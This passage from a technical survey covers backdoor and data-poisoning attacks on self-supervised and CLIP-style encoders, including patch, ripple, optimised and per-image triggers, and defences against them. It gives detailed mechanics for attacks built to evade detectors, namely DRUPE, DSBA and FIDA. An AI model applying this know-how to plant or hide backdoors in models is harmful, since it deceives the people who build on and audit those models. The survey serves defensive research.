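Yao and colleagues state in their abstract that ToxicTextCLIP bypasses all three defences. This claim is fair for CleanCLIP but too strong for SafeCLIP, which cut the trigger word's success by two thirds. Even with SafeCLIP, a boat still appeared among the first ten results for 67.7% of the triggered queries.

CleanCLIP hardly affected the trigger word. This may be because a rare string like "zx" rarely if ever appears in clean captions, so fine-tuning on them barely changes its embedding. The defence might work better against a trigger in images, but these experiments only cover poisoning through text. The single-photograph results come from just 24 photographs, so each photograph accounts for about four percentage points. A single run on 24 photographs could not produce SafeCLIP's 64.2%, so that figure is either an average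 over several runs or a mistake.

### Finding the poisoned pairs

Another option is to find the poisoned pairs and delete them. Huang and colleagues noticed that these pairs have unusually few close neighbours among the embeddings CLIP learns. One way to measure this is to compare how isolated a pair is with how isolated its neighbours are. If *d*ₖ(*q*) is the distance from an embedding *q* to its *k*-th nearest neighbour, the score is

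$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in \mathrm{NN}_k(q)} \frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}$$

where the sum runs over the *k* nearest neighbours of *q*. Take *k* = 3 and an embedding whose third neighbour is 0.6 away. If the same distance is 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3 for its three neighbours, the ratios are 3, 2 and 2, and the score is 2.33. An embedding in an evenly filled region scores about 1. A refined version raises each ratio to a power that depends on the local dimension of the data. With a power of 4, the score in this example rises to about 38, so outliers stand out more.

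Triggered images probably count as isolated, despite being so similar to each other, because they are rare. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a random sample of 10,000 pairs contains about one poisoned pair, and its nearest neighbours in the sample are clean. If the sample contained more than *k* poisoned pairs, they could be each other's neighbours and look normal. The sample size and the choice of *k* therefore matter, especially against an attacker who can add many poisoned pairs.

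Huang and colleagues report that such general outlier detectors find poisoned pairs with high accuracy, while detectors designed for supervised backdoors can fail. The general detectors can clean a dataset the size of Conceptual Captions in 15 minutes on four A100 graphics processors, and the developer does not need to know the trigger, the target or the number of poisoned pairs. However, Huang and colleagues focus mainly on poisoned images. ToxicTextCLIP uses ordinary photographs with fluent captions, and these pairs may be harder to detect.

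Huang and colleagues also ran the detector on the original Conceptual Captions data, which they had not poisoned, and report finding an unintentional backdoor tied to an image of a birthday cake. A popular public model from the OpenCLIP project had learned it. An accidental pattern in web data can evidently have the same effect as an attack. Nothing suggests that someone planted this backdoor, and the earlier search for malicious domains in the same dataset had found none.

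## Backdoors planted through unlabelled images

An attacker can plant a backdoor in an encoder trained on images alone, without captions, by adding a trigger only to images of one class. The encoder can then learn the trigger as a feature of that class. *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (Saha, Tejankar and colleagues, 2021) introduced this attack.

### A patch on 650 photographs

Saha and colleagues used ImageNet-100, a random selection of 100 ImageNet classes with about 127,000 training photographs. They picked a target class, such as Rottweilers, and pasted a coloured square 50 pixels wide at a random place on half of its photographs, poisoning about 650 images, or 0.5% of the dataset. They then trained an encoder on the whole dataset, as an unsuspecting developer would, and added a linear probe trained on clean, correctly labelled images.

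To measure the backdoor, they pasted the trigger on all 5,000 test photographs and counted how many of the 4,950 that don't show a Rottweiler were classified as one. With BYOL, the count was 966 (about 20%) for the poisoned encoder and 32 for an encoder trained on clean data. On photographs without the trigger, the poisoned encoder reached 62.5% accuracy and the clean one 60.0%, so an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the backdoor.

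The next table averages these false positives over ten target classes. MSF is similar to BYOL but also pulls an image's representation towards those of its nearest neighbours. RotNet learns by predicting how far an image has been rotated, and Jigsaw by predicting the order of shuffled pieces.

| Training method | False positives, clean encoder | False positives, poisoned encoder | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
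| BYOL | 15 | 1,442 | 29% |
| MSF | 13 | 830 | 17% |
| MoCoV2 | 23 | 461 | 9% |
| Masked autoencoder | 13 | 82 | 2% |
| RotNet | 49 | 63 | 1% |
| Jigsaw | 47 | 58 | 1% |

Results for individual target classes varied widely around the averages. BYOL produced 289 false positives when the target was vacuum cleaners and 3,682 when it was gas masks. Each class had its own trigger, so the results don't show whether the class or the trigger caused the difference.

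The attack also needs a fair number of poisoned images. With MoCoV2, poisoning every photograph of the class raised the average number of false positives to 1,683, but poisoning about 65 had almost no effect. False captions make the attack easier, since Carlini and Terzis succeeded 50% of the time with 300 poisoned pairs in a far larger dataset.

On the full ImageNet dataset, Saha and colleagues poisoned all the Rottweiler photographs, which made up 0.1% of the data. The trigger caused 1,013 images to be misclassified as Rottweilers, compared with 52 for a clean encoder, and many others to be misclassified as Dobermans or other breeds. The encoder had evidently linked the patch to dogs in general. An attacker can also target a broad category deliberately. When Saha and colleagues spread the same number of poisoned images over ten kinds of cat, five of the ten classes with the most false positives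 were cats.

### Why one triggered view is not enough

Saha and colleagues think the attack works because the patch looks nearly the same in two random crops of an image, while the dog looks different. The encoder can therefore match the crops easily by detecting the patch. Because the patch appears only with Rottweilers, the encoder learns to associate it with them.

A rival explanation is that a random crop sometimes leaves the patch out of one view. Training would then pull a view with the patch towards a view without it, which could teach the encoder to represent the patch and the dog similarly. To test this, Saha and colleagues changed MoCoV2's training so that one view always came from the poisoned photograph and the other from the clean original. False positives fell from 461 to 52. They also tried adding triggered photographs from random classes, with the patch allowed in both views,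 to help the encoder learn to detect the patch, but false positives stayed low, at 47.

The results for Jigsaw and RotNet fit the easy-cue account, since neither method trains the encoder to represent two views of an image similarly. But these encoders were also poor, with linear probes classifying only about 20% of clean images correctly. An encoder that barely recognises Rottweilers can form only a weak association between them and the trigger.

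The masked autoencoder is a better test, but Saha and colleagues fine-tuned its whole network because it did badly with a linear probe, and fine-tuning could itself have weakened the backdoor. Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, report figures that help to separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of the training task. They poisoned a vision transformer trained with MoCoV3, which does compare views. It gave an average of 1,709 false positives with a linear probe and 686 after fine-tuning, while a fine-tuned masked autoencoder of the same size gave about 98. Fine-tuning therefore explains part of the masked autoencoder's resistance, and the training task probably explains much of the rest. The averages cover ten target classes for MoCoV3 and four for the masked autoencoder, but that difference is unlikely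 to account for a sevenfold gap.

### CTRL: a ripple that survives cropping

A patch has drawbacks for the attacker because people can see it and random cropping often cuts it off. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2022) showed the effect of cropping by always placing the patch in the lower right corner of the training images. The attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 fell to about 11%, roughly chance.

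Their own attack, CTRL, uses a faint ripple instead. Any image can be written as a sum of wave patterns, from slow changes across the whole picture to fine texture. CTRL separates an image's brightness from its colour, raises the strength of two wave patterns in the colour channels by a fixed amount, and converts the result back into an ordinary image. The ripple is hard to see because people notice changes in colour less than changes in brightness. It repeats across the whole image, so nearly every crop contains some of it.

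The attacker adds the ripple to randomly chosen images of the target class and needs no information about the victim's encoder. The ripple can be stronger at test time than in the training data, where it has to go unnoticed for months. Li and colleagues used a strength of 50 for the poisoned images and 100 for the test images they wanted misclassified.

### The entanglement argument

Li and colleagues explain the attack with a simplified model. Let *x* be a photograph of the target class, *r* the trigger and *x*\* the photograph with the trigger added. They assume that the encoder *f* mixes the two linearly:

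$$f(x_*) = (1-\alpha)\, f(x) + \alpha\, f(r)$$

where the mixing weight α, between 0 and 1, says how much the trigger contributes. Training pulls together two views of the triggered photograph. Marking the second view with a plus sign and multiplying out, their similarity is

$$f(x_*)^{\top} f(x_*^+) = (1-\alpha)^2 f(x)^{\top} f(x^+) + \alpha^2 f(r)^{\top} f(r^+) + \alpha(1-\alpha)\big(f(x)^{\top} f(r^+) + f(r)^{\top} f(x^+)\big)$$

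The first term compares the photograph with itself, the second compares the trigger with itself, and the last compares the photograph with the trigger. Li and colleagues locate the backdoor in this last term.

With α = 0.3, the three weights are 0.49, 0.09 and 0.21, and the last one counts twice. Suppose the two views of the photograph have a similarity of 1, as do the two views of the trigger. If the trigger's embedding is perpendicular to the photograph's, the total is 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. Raising the similarity between the trigger and the photograph to 0.5 increases the total to 0.79, and the total reaches 1 when their embeddings coincide. Training for higher similarity therefore seems to move the trigger's embedding towards the target class, which Li and colleagues call entanglement. An image of another class that carries the trigger then shares part of its embedding with the target class.

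The derivation depends on linear mixing, which Li and colleagues say holds approximately for certain encoders. It also has a gap, because contrastive losses usually compare only the directions of embeddings, not their lengths. In the perpendicular case above, the two triggered views have identical embeddings, each with a squared length of 0.58. Once these are scaled to length 1, their similarity is already 1, so training gains nothing by moving the trigger. The formula shows how entanglement might arise, but experiments provide better evidence that it does.

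Li and colleagues measured how close triggered images of all classes were to the target class by finding their 100 nearest clean images in the embedding space. As they strengthened the trigger ripple in both training and testing, the share of these neighbours from the target class rose from 0 to 100% and then fell back to 0. The attack's success rate rose and fell in much the same way.

They also derive a lower bound on the average similarity between a triggered image of another class and a clean image of the target class:

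$$\alpha - \frac{\epsilon}{2(1-\alpha)}$$

where ε is a small number below 1. For ε = 0.2, the bound is 0.16 at α = 0.3, 0.37 at α = 0.7 and −0.10 at α = 0.9. A falling lower bound doesn't prove that the similarity falls, but the pattern agrees with the measurements. A weak trigger barely affects the embedding, and a very strong one drowns out the photograph's own content, so that training has nothing left to tie the trigger to.

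### Where the 99% comes from

CTRL's abstract reports a success rate of at least 99% with at most 1% of the training data poisoned, but the rates in its main results are much lower. At a 1% poisoning rate, the attack succeeded on 62–85% of CIFAR-10 images, depending on whether the victim used SimCLR, BYOL or SimSiam (a simpler relative of BYOL). On ImageNet-100, with images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, it succeeded on 20–39%.

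The 99% success rate comes from a separate experiment with SimCLR on CIFAR-10, in which Li and colleagues raised the ripple's strength at test time to 250, five times its strength in the poisoned images. An attacker can do this because they control the test image, but a stronger ripple is easier to detect. The success rate at a strength of 50 is unclear, because the paper's text gives 36% while one of its tables gives 67.3% for what looks like the same setting.

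The backdoor can persist when the encoder is used for a new task. Li and colleagues trained a poisoned SimCLR encoder on CIFAR-100 and used it to classify CIFAR-10 images. Adding the ripple to the images cut accuracy from 55.7% to 20.5%. When the target class didn't exist in the new task, the classifier tended to assign triggered images to a similar class, such as "bus" for an encoder poisoned with "truck". Fine-tuning the whole network on the original task lowered the attack's success rate only from 86.3% to 71.7%.

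### The label makes a different kind of backdoor

In supervised learning, the label does the work of joining trigger and class. Wang, Karami and colleagues (2022), in *Training Set Cleansing of Backdoor Poisoning by Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, show this with a linear classifier. Suppose the classifier prefers "dog" to "truck" by a margin of at least τ for a photograph of a dog. The attacker adds a trigger Δ*x* to the same photograph and labels it "truck", and training makes the classifier prefer "truck" by at least τ. Adding the two conditions removes the photograph and leaves

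$$(w_{\text{truck}} - w_{\text{dog}}) \cdot \Delta x \ge 2\tau$$

where each *w* holds the classifier's weights for a class. With a margin of 1, the trigger alone must shift the scores by at least 2, so it has to count for more than the evidence for the dog needs to. Nothing in this argument requires the triggered dog to resemble a truck inside the network. Both only have to end up with the same answer.

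*On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2023) compared supervised and contrastive training using the same types of trigger. In the supervised networks, the poisoned images formed a cluster well apart from clean images with the same label, while in the contrastive encoders they overlapped with clean images of the target class. For MoCo on CIFAR-100, about 31% of the nearest neighbours of a clean target image were poisoned, and roughly the same share came from the target class itself.

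In supervised training, the trigger is much easier to learn than real objects, so the loss on poisoned images drops early, sometimes to nearly zero within a few epochs. In contrastive training, the loss on poisoned and clean images fell at a similar pace, because matching two views of a poisoned image still involves its ordinary content.

Supervised attacks and attacks on SimCLR differ most clearly in how they respond to a larger trigger. As the patch grew, the success rate of supervised attacks rose to about 100% and stayed there. With SimCLR, on CIFAR-10 images that are 32 pixels wide, a 5-pixel-wide patch succeeded 57% of the time and a 10-pixel-wide patch 0.1% of the time. This is consistent with the idea that the attack works only if the image's own content remains visible.

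The CTRL paper of 2022 concludes that label-free and supervised training are comparably vulnerable. The comparison of 2023 supports this on small images but not on ImageNet-100, where attacks on supervised training with three kinds of trigger succeeded 84–98% of the time, while the ripple succeeded 42–48% of the time against contrastive encoders. That gap reflects the choice of trigger as well as the training, because later triggers did far better than the ripple on the same dataset.

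### Why supervised defences miss the poison

Many defences against supervised backdoors look for poisoned images that differ noticeably from the rest. Li and colleagues tested several of these defences on contrastive encoders, and most failed.

Anti-Backdoor Learning flags the training images whose loss falls fastest. When it flagged 1% of CIFAR-10, it caught 92.8% of the poisoned images in supervised training but 2.4% in contrastive training, where random selection would have caught about 1%. A second method, SCAn, is designed to find a class whose embeddings seem to come from two groups. With a false alarm rate of 0.5%, it detected 63% of images with the ripple in supervised training and 28% in contrastive training.

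SCAn's failure depends partly on the trigger. With a patch trigger and a 2% false alarm rate, it detected 76.7% of triggered images for the contrastive encoder, not far below the 85.5% for the supervised network. Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct the trigger from a finished model, also had mixed results. It clearly detected the patch backdoor in the supervised network, but it missed both contrastive backdoors, and its average score for the supervised network with the ripple trigger was below the detection threshold.

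Pruning is another common remedy. Fine-pruning removes the neurons that are least active on clean images, on the assumption that the backdoor uses separate neurons. Removing about 240 neurons eliminated the backdoor in the supervised model. In the contrastive encoder, the attack's success rate and clean accuracy fell together, so a defender would have to remove nearly the whole layer to eliminate the backdoor.

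Li and colleagues found that triggered images lie much closer to one another in the embedding space than clean images of any class do, even though they sit in the target class's part of the space. A defender can therefore look for unusually dense groups of embeddings, delete the images in them and train again. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, one version of this defence removed 96.6% of the poisoned images and 10.2% of the clean ones, which cut the attack's success rate to 13.3%. With a different setting, it removed 80.1% of the poisoned images, and the hundred or so that remained were enough for a success rate of 43.8%.

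Huang and colleagues found the reverse in CLIP's training data, where poisoned pairs had few close neighbours, probably because the poisoning rate was far lower. A defender who doesn't know the rate would have to look for both patterns.

### Label-free training as a cleaning tool

When the attacker does rely on false labels, an encoder trained without labels can expose them. Wang and colleagues propose a defence based on this idea. They stamped a trigger on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and changed their labels to the target class. A classifier trained on this data assigned 98.4% of triggered test images to the target class.

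Wang and colleagues then trained a SimCLR encoder on the same images without the labels. The encoder placed dog images containing the trigger near other dog images, because the trigger changed little in the picture. They compared each image's label with those of its nearest neighbours and rejected the image if most of the neighbours had a different label. This removed about 97% of the poisoned images and 11% of the clean ones.

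About 32 poisoned images remained after filtering, and the attack still succeeded 68.9% of the time. Wang and colleagues therefore also took the rejected images whose neighbours' labels agreed most strongly and gave them that label. A dog image containing the trigger returned to the training set labelled as a dog, which trained the classifier to ignore the trigger. Together, filtering and relabelling cut the attack's success rate to 4.2% and lowered clean accuracy from 94.2% to 92.4%.

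The method would not stop Saha and colleagues' attack, because the poisoned images in that attack really are Rottweilers and comparing labels with neighbours would find nothing wrong with them.

### PatchSearch: finding the patch by pasting it elsewhere

A defender of an unlabelled dataset has to find the trigger without knowing the target class. Tejankar and colleagues' PatchSearch does this by testing suspicious patches on other images.

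PatchSearch first trains an encoder on the poisoned data and sorts the embeddings into 1,000 clusters. Poisoned images tend to end up together. For a given image, it uses Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of an image that most influence a network's output, to find what placed the image in its cluster. It then cuts out the most influential square, 60 pixels wide, and pastes it onto 1,000 other images. These are chosen from near the centres of their own clusters, so they don't move easily. The original image's poison score is the number of them that move to its cluster. A real trigger should move many, whereas an ordinary feature such as a dog's ear might move a few.

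Scoring every image would take too long, so PatchSearch scores only about 6% of the dataset. In each round, it scores two random images per cluster and drops the quarter of the clusters with the lowest scores, until none are left. In tests with BYOL, 99.5% of the 20 highest-scoring images were poisoned on average.

PatchSearch then uses those 20 patches to train a second network, the poison classifier. It pastes them onto random photographs to make poisoned examples and uses the dataset's other photographs as clean examples. Some of these clean examples are in fact poisoned, so it leaves out the images with the highest scores and stops training early. The finished classifier checks the whole dataset, and the defender removes the images it flags and trains a new encoder on the rest.

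With BYOL and 0.5% poisoning, the classifier found 98.0% of the poisoned images, and 58.8% of the images it removed were poisoned. It removed only about 1,100 of the 127,000 images, so the false alarms did little harm. On a dataset with no poison, PatchSearch removed about 5% of the images, and the encoder's accuracy on images with a patch fell from 64.6% to 63.2%.

Tejankar and colleagues also tested i-CutMix, which changes the training instead of the data. It pastes a random piece of one image onto another and adjusts the loss to reflect how much of each image is visible. The next table gives results for both defences on a vision transformer trained with MoCoV3 when all images of the target class were poisoned.

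| Encoder | Accuracy, no trigger | Accuracy, trigger present | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean data | 70.5% | 64.7% | 0.5% |
| Poisoned, no defence | 70.7% | 37.7% | 51.2% |
| i-CutMix | 75.5% | 70.2% | 8.8% |
| PatchSearch | 70.1% | 63.7% | 1.5% |
| PatchSearch and i-CutMix | 75.0% | 74.0% | 0.8% |

The paper's abstract gives 38.2%, but its table gives 37.7%. PatchSearch restores the encoder's accuracy almost to that of an encoder trained on clean data. Even a clean encoder loses some accuracy when the trigger is present, because the patch hides part of the image.

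i-CutMix works remarkably well for such a simple method, and it also improves ordinary accuracy. Its effect seems to depend on what is pasted. In a test with Rottweilers as the target, pasting pieces of other images without adjusting the loss reduced false positives from 1,412 to 104. Pasting a black square resulted in 1,333 false positives, and pasting a square of random noise resulted in 1,480. The full method, which adjusts the loss, resulted in 268 but gave higher accuracy. Tejankar and colleagues suggest that pieces of real images force the encoder to use the whole picture instead of relying on any one small area.

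PatchSearch needs an encoder that has learned the backdoor well. It could not detect the poison in a small MoCoV2 network because the attack on that network was too weak, so Tejankar and colleagues first cleaned the data with a more vulnerable encoder. PatchSearch also assumes that the trigger is a patch smaller than the objects in the picture, whereas CTRL's ripple covers the whole image and leaves no patch to cut out.

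### Distillation on clean data

Saha and colleagues had proposed their own defence, which keeps the poisoned encoder as a teacher. A new encoder, the student, learns to imitate it on clean images. For each image, the student learns to reproduce how similar the teacher's embedding is to those of a set of reference images. Since none of the training images carries the trigger, the student is never trained to reproduce the teacher's response to it.

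With clean images equal to 25% of the training set, distillation cut MoCoV2's false positives from 1,683 to 38, but accuracy on clean images fell from 50.1% to 44.6%. With clean images equal to 5% of the training set, accuracy fell to 32.1%. In the same setting, PatchSearch kept 49.4% accuracy with 50 false positives and needed no trusted data. Someone who collected a dataset from the web because they couldn't check it would probably struggle to obtain clean images equal to a quarter of it.

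### Training the trigger against a simulated victim

The patch and the ripple are both fixed, hand-picked patterns. Sun and colleagues argue that uniformity works against such patterns, because contrastive training pushes different images apart even when they share a trigger, which weakens the link between the trigger and the target class. Their method, bi-level trigger optimisation, searches for a trigger that stays effective despite this.

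The attacker trains a network *g* with weights ψ, the generator, which adds a faint change to any image, limited to 8/255 per pixel value. At the same time, the attacker trains a stand-in for the victim's encoder. The problem to solve is

$$\max_{\psi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{sim}\big(f_\theta(t_1(g_\psi(x))),\, f_\theta(t_2(x_r))\big)\big] \quad \text{with} \quad \theta = \arg\min_{\theta} \mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}(\text{poisoned data})$$

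where *x* is any image, *x*ᵣ is an image of the target class, and *t*₁ and *t*₂ are random alterations. The condition on the right says that the stand-in encoder has gone through contrastive training on data poisoned with the current trigger. The left side improves the trigger so that any image carrying it lands near the target class, even after cropping and recolouring. The search alternates between the two steps and restarts the encoder from time to time, so that the trigger doesn't become specialised to one network.

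The generator changes each image differently, which Sun and colleagues think is why uniformity harms its trigger less. Their stand-in model used SimSiam, but the trigger also worked on SimCLR and BYOL. Across eight network designs, its success rates were 87–93% on CIFAR-10.

The next table compares the success rates in the 2022 CTRL paper with those Sun and colleagues measured in 2024. It gives the range over SimCLR, BYOL and SimSiam at 1% poisoning.

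| Dataset | Patch, 2022 | CTRL, 2022 | Patch, 2024 | CTRL, 2024 | Bi-level, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 33–53% | 62–85% | 13–21% | 24–35% | 85–95% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4–6% | 42–84% | 10–42% | 53–86% | 86–92% |
| ImageNet-100 | 6–10% | 20–39% | 6–14% | 36–47% | 96–99.8% |

CTRL did much worse on CIFAR-10 in the later tests. The encoders in those tests had about 90% clean accuracy, compared with 80–82% in the original, so the victim's training probably has a large effect on the attack. But the three attacks rank in the same order throughout the 2024 results, and only the bi-level trigger comes close to matching supervised attacks on ImageNet-100.

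CTRL's success also depends on how the victim alters images during training. When Sun and colleagues added blurring on ImageNet-100, CTRL's success rate fell from 35.6% to 1.0%, no better than guessing, while the bi-level trigger still succeeded 99.1% of the time. Blurring removes fine ripples like those in CTRL's trigger. SimCLR normally includes blurring, but the original CTRL tests left it out.

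Existing defences gave limited protection against the new trigger. On CIFAR-10, distillation lowered its success rate only from 90.3% to 81.1%, possibly because the trigger resembles real features of the target class, such as tentacle-like shapes when the target is a nautilus. A student model that learns those features from clean images may also respond to the trigger. The best defence tested, a form of adversarial training called I-BAU, still left a success rate of 56.9% and reduced clean accuracy by more than ten points.

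### Crops, clusters and reconstructed images

Other attacks exploit random cropping. According to Sun and colleagues, the CorruptEncoder attack (2022) combines an object of the target class, a background and the trigger in one image, so that training may crop the object into one view and the trigger into the other. *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (2025) calculates the best layout for such an image. It reports a higher success rate than earlier poisoning attacks, no loss of clean accuracy, and resistance to common defences.

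These attacks are compatible with Saha and colleagues' finding that a trigger in only one view doesn't work. In that test, both views usually still showed part of the dog, so the encoder could match them by the dog and ignore the patch. If the triggered view contains no dog, the patch is the most reliable feature in it, and the encoder is more likely to associate the patch with the object in the other view.

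Backdoor attacks have also spread beyond image classifiers. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (Kuniyilh and Machacy, 2026) reviews attacks on contrastive learning for graphs and for federated learning, in which many parties train one model together and a malicious party can submit corrupted updates. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026) targets networks that sort images into groups, a task that may involve no labels at any stage.

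Defenders have begun to use other large models that the attacker hasn't touched. Recent proposals for self-supervised encoders include *The Platonic Defense* (2026) and *DEFUSE* (2026). DEFUSE checks images at test time by using public generative models to reconstruct a picture from the suspicious encoder's embedding, then comparing what the reconstruction and the original show. If a photograph of a dog carries a trigger for "truck", the reconstruction should look something like a truck, and the mismatch reveals the trigger.

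This doesn't depend on the trigger's shape, so in principle it covers ripples as well as patches. It could still work less well when the target class looks similar to the true one, as with two breeds of dog. The defender needs no access to the training data, so DEFUSE is also meant for encoders whose trainer planted the backdoor on purpose.

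## Backdoors written into a published encoder's weights

In *BadEncoder* (2021), Jia, Liu and Gong trained a clean encoder further to add a backdoor, which classifiers built on that encoder inherit.

### BadEncoder's two goals

The attacker needs a clean encoder *f*, some unlabelled images, a trigger, and at least one reference image of the target class. Training changes a copy of the encoder, *f*′, with two goals. An image with the trigger should get an embedding close to the reference image's, and an image without the trigger should keep the embedding that *f* gave it. Wang, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *DSBA*, build a newer attack on this idea and write the two goals as one loss:

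$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{sim}(f'(x_*),\, z)\big] \;-\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{sim}(f'(x),\, f(x))\big]$$

Here *x*\* is the image *x* with the trigger added, *z* is the embedding of the reference image (or a combination of several), and λ sets how much the second goal counts.

Suppose the clean encoder gives a photograph of a dog the embedding (1, 0) and the reference photograph of a lorry (0, 1). Before the attack, adding the trigger moves the dog's embedding only slightly, to (0.98, 0.2). With λ = 1, the loss is −0.2 − 1 = −1.2. After training, the dog with the trigger might be at (0.14, 0.99) and the dog without it at (0.99, 0.14). Both similarities are then 0.99 and the loss is −1.98, close to the minimum of −2. The two goals conflict little because they apply to different images. Training for the second goal, preserving embeddings when the trigger is absent, is much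 like DeACL's training on clean images, with the clean encoder as the teacher.

The attacker doesn't need access to the victim's classifier. If a dog image with the trigger has nearly the same embedding as the reference photograph of a lorry, a classifier that labels the photograph a lorry will almost certainly label the dog a lorry too. The attacker does have to guess that the downstream task includes the target class. If it doesn't, triggered images will probably still end up in one class, but the attacker can't choose which.

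Jia, Liu and Gong attacked two image encoders, one that Google had trained on ImageNet and one from OpenAI's CLIP. They report that the attack had high success rates and preserved downstream accuracy, and that the defences they tested were insufficient. Later groups got different success rates. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *FIDA*, measured 92.6% on a face encoder, and *DEFUSE* reports 84.1% for an 18-layer network.

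### More control, but less access

An attacker who poisons unlabelled images, as Saha and colleagues did, does not need to control training, so random crops and colour changes can spoil the trigger. A BadEncoder attacker chooses the loss and the length of training, and can test the backdoor before publishing the encoder. The attack also takes little computation compared with training an encoder from scratch. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned their face encoder on 24,939 images, with ten reference images for the target. Wang and colleagues needed about ten hours on one A100 GPU, which they say is twice what BadEncoder needs.

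Attackers who control training usually succeed more often, but good poisoning can match them. In DEFUSE's tests on 18-layer networks, Saha and colleagues' patch succeeded 51.2% of the time and BadEncoder 84.1%, but the bi-level trigger, which attackers can plant through data alone, reached 87.2%. *The Platonic Defense* tested seven attacks, five of which work through data, on a DINO vision transformer. Their average success rate was 99.18%, so none can have been below 94%. The original poisoning studies reported much lower rates for several of these attacks, so this set-up probably favoured the attacker.

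An attacker who alters an encoder's weights still has to get victims to use the altered file, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their attack works only on people who use an encoder from an untrusted source. Poisoned training data can also affect people who download only from a well-known developer, because the developer may have trained on it unknowingly. A cryptographic hash of the official weights lets users detect a copy that someone altered later, but not a backdoor that the publisher planted.

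### DECREE: searching for a small trigger

*Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (Feng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) proposed DECREE, a method for checking an encoder before building anything on it. The method relies on the way a backdoor trigger gives very different photographs nearly the same embedding. A small patch may be enough to do this with a backdoored encoder, whereas a pattern usually has to cover much of each photograph with a clean one.

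DECREE searches for the smallest pattern that makes the embeddings of many images alike. The search needs some images, which don't have to come from the encoder's training data, and enough access to the encoder to optimise the pattern, which normally means access to its weights. It doesn't need labels, the real trigger or the target class. DECREE then measures the pattern's size and flags the encoder if the result is below a threshold, which Wang and colleagues give as 0.1.

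Feng and colleagues report more than 95% accuracy in most cases. For one category of attack on encoders trained with image-text pairs, they had to raise the threshold slightly. They knew the attack category when they did this, but a defender who downloads an unfamiliar encoder may not.

DECREE works best when the backdoor's trigger is one fixed, compact pattern. An attacker who knows about DECREE can therefore use a trigger that is spread over the whole image or differs between images.

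### Hiding among normal embeddings

BadEncoder pulls all triggered images towards the same reference embedding. When Wang and colleagues plotted the embeddings in two dimensions, the triggered images formed a cluster separate from the clean ones. Beatrix, a detector that looks for unusual statistics in a network's features, classified about 97% of clean and triggered images correctly.

Tao and colleagues designed DRUPE (2024) to be harder to detect. According to DEFUSE and FIDA, DRUPE adds training terms that make the distribution of triggered embeddings resemble that of clean ones. In Chen and colleagues' test on face images, DRUPE's attack succeeded 97.1% of the time, compared with 92.6% for BadEncoder. But classifiers built on its encoder correctly classified only 65.6% of clean images, compared with 74.3% for BadEncoder and 76.3% for an encoder with no backdoor. This loss of accuracy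 could itself make a user suspicious.

DRUPE is harder to detect with some methods but not others. The DEFUSE results below are areas under the precision-recall curve, where a perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores about 0.5 when half the images carry the trigger. DeDe reconstructs an image from its embedding and compares the pixels with the original.

| Detector | BadEncoder | DRUPE |
|---|---|---|
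| Local outlier detector of Huang and colleagues | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| DeDe | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| DEFUSE | 0.89 | 0.81 |

Two of the three detectors did better against DRUPE, although Tao and colleagues had designed it to be stealthier. Image size may have affected DeDe's results, since its developers used 64 by 64 pixel images and the images here were 224 by 224.

### DSBA: a different trigger for every image

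DSBA combines DRUPE's aim with triggers that vary from image to image. It trains two networks in turn, the first of which is the backdoored encoder. The encoder's loss includes BadEncoder's two goals and a term that makes triggered and clean embeddings similarly distributed. This term compares their means and variances and includes a general measure of how much the two distributions differ. Another term keeps triggered images visually close to the originals.

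The second network, the generator, produces a separate trigger for each image. Its training rewards triggers that move the embedding towards the target and penalises visible changes, rough textures and any pixel change above a limit, typically 8/255. At first only the generator trains. After that, the encoder trains every epoch and the generator every third epoch, so each adapts to the other.

Wang and colleagues tested DSBA on nine combinations of pre-training and downstream datasets. It succeeded on 93.1–99.7% of triggered images, and clean accuracy stayed within three percentage points of that of an encoder with no backdoor. The best of the other hidden-trigger attacks they compared, IMPERATIVE, succeeded on 71.4–87.2%. This comparison does not include BadEncoder or DRUPE, so it doesn't show whether hiding the trigger makes DSBA less effective.

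DSBA evaded all the detectors in the study. For encoders trained on CIFAR-10, the patterns DECREE found had sizes of 0.15 to 0.36, above the threshold of 0.1. But the right threshold depends on the values for clean encoders. If those are well above 0.36, a defender could catch DSBA by raising the threshold, as Feng and colleagues did for one category of attack. The result against Beatrix is more convincing, because Beatrix's accuracy fell below 50%, no better than guessing.

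It is less clear which part of DSBA makes it hard to detect. Wang and colleagues say the term that aligns the distributions makes the attack harder to detect, but when they compared versions with and without each term, they reported success rates and image quality, not detection rates. Removing the alignment term lowered the success rate only from 99.67% to 99.51%.

### FIDA: a backdoor that reacts to noise

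Some detectors perturb an image and measure how much its embedding changes. With a strong backdoor, a triggered image's embedding often stays at the target despite added noise, while an ordinary image's embedding moves more. SymND, a defence for face encoders, looks for this unusual stability.

FIDA trains the stability away. Chen and colleagues keep goals like BadEncoder's and add the term

$$L_{\text{instability}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{sim}\big(f'(x_* + \Delta),\, f'(x_*)\big)\big]$$

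where Δ is random noise with a standard deviation of 30 pixel steps. Since training lowers this similarity, a triggered face lands on the target, but the same face with added noise lands elsewhere. (The paper's step-by-step algorithm compares the noisy triggered face with the clean face instead, which is a different objective.)

The triggers are thickened eyebrows, red lips, glasses or a beard, added to a face so that they could pass as ordinary. A program finds landmarks on each face and fits the trigger to them, so the trigger's position and shape vary between images. These triggers are less conspicuous than a coloured square, and some have an obvious physical counterpart. Chen and colleagues simulated blur, compression and sensor noise, but caution that such tests don't show that the attack works in uncontrolled physical settings.

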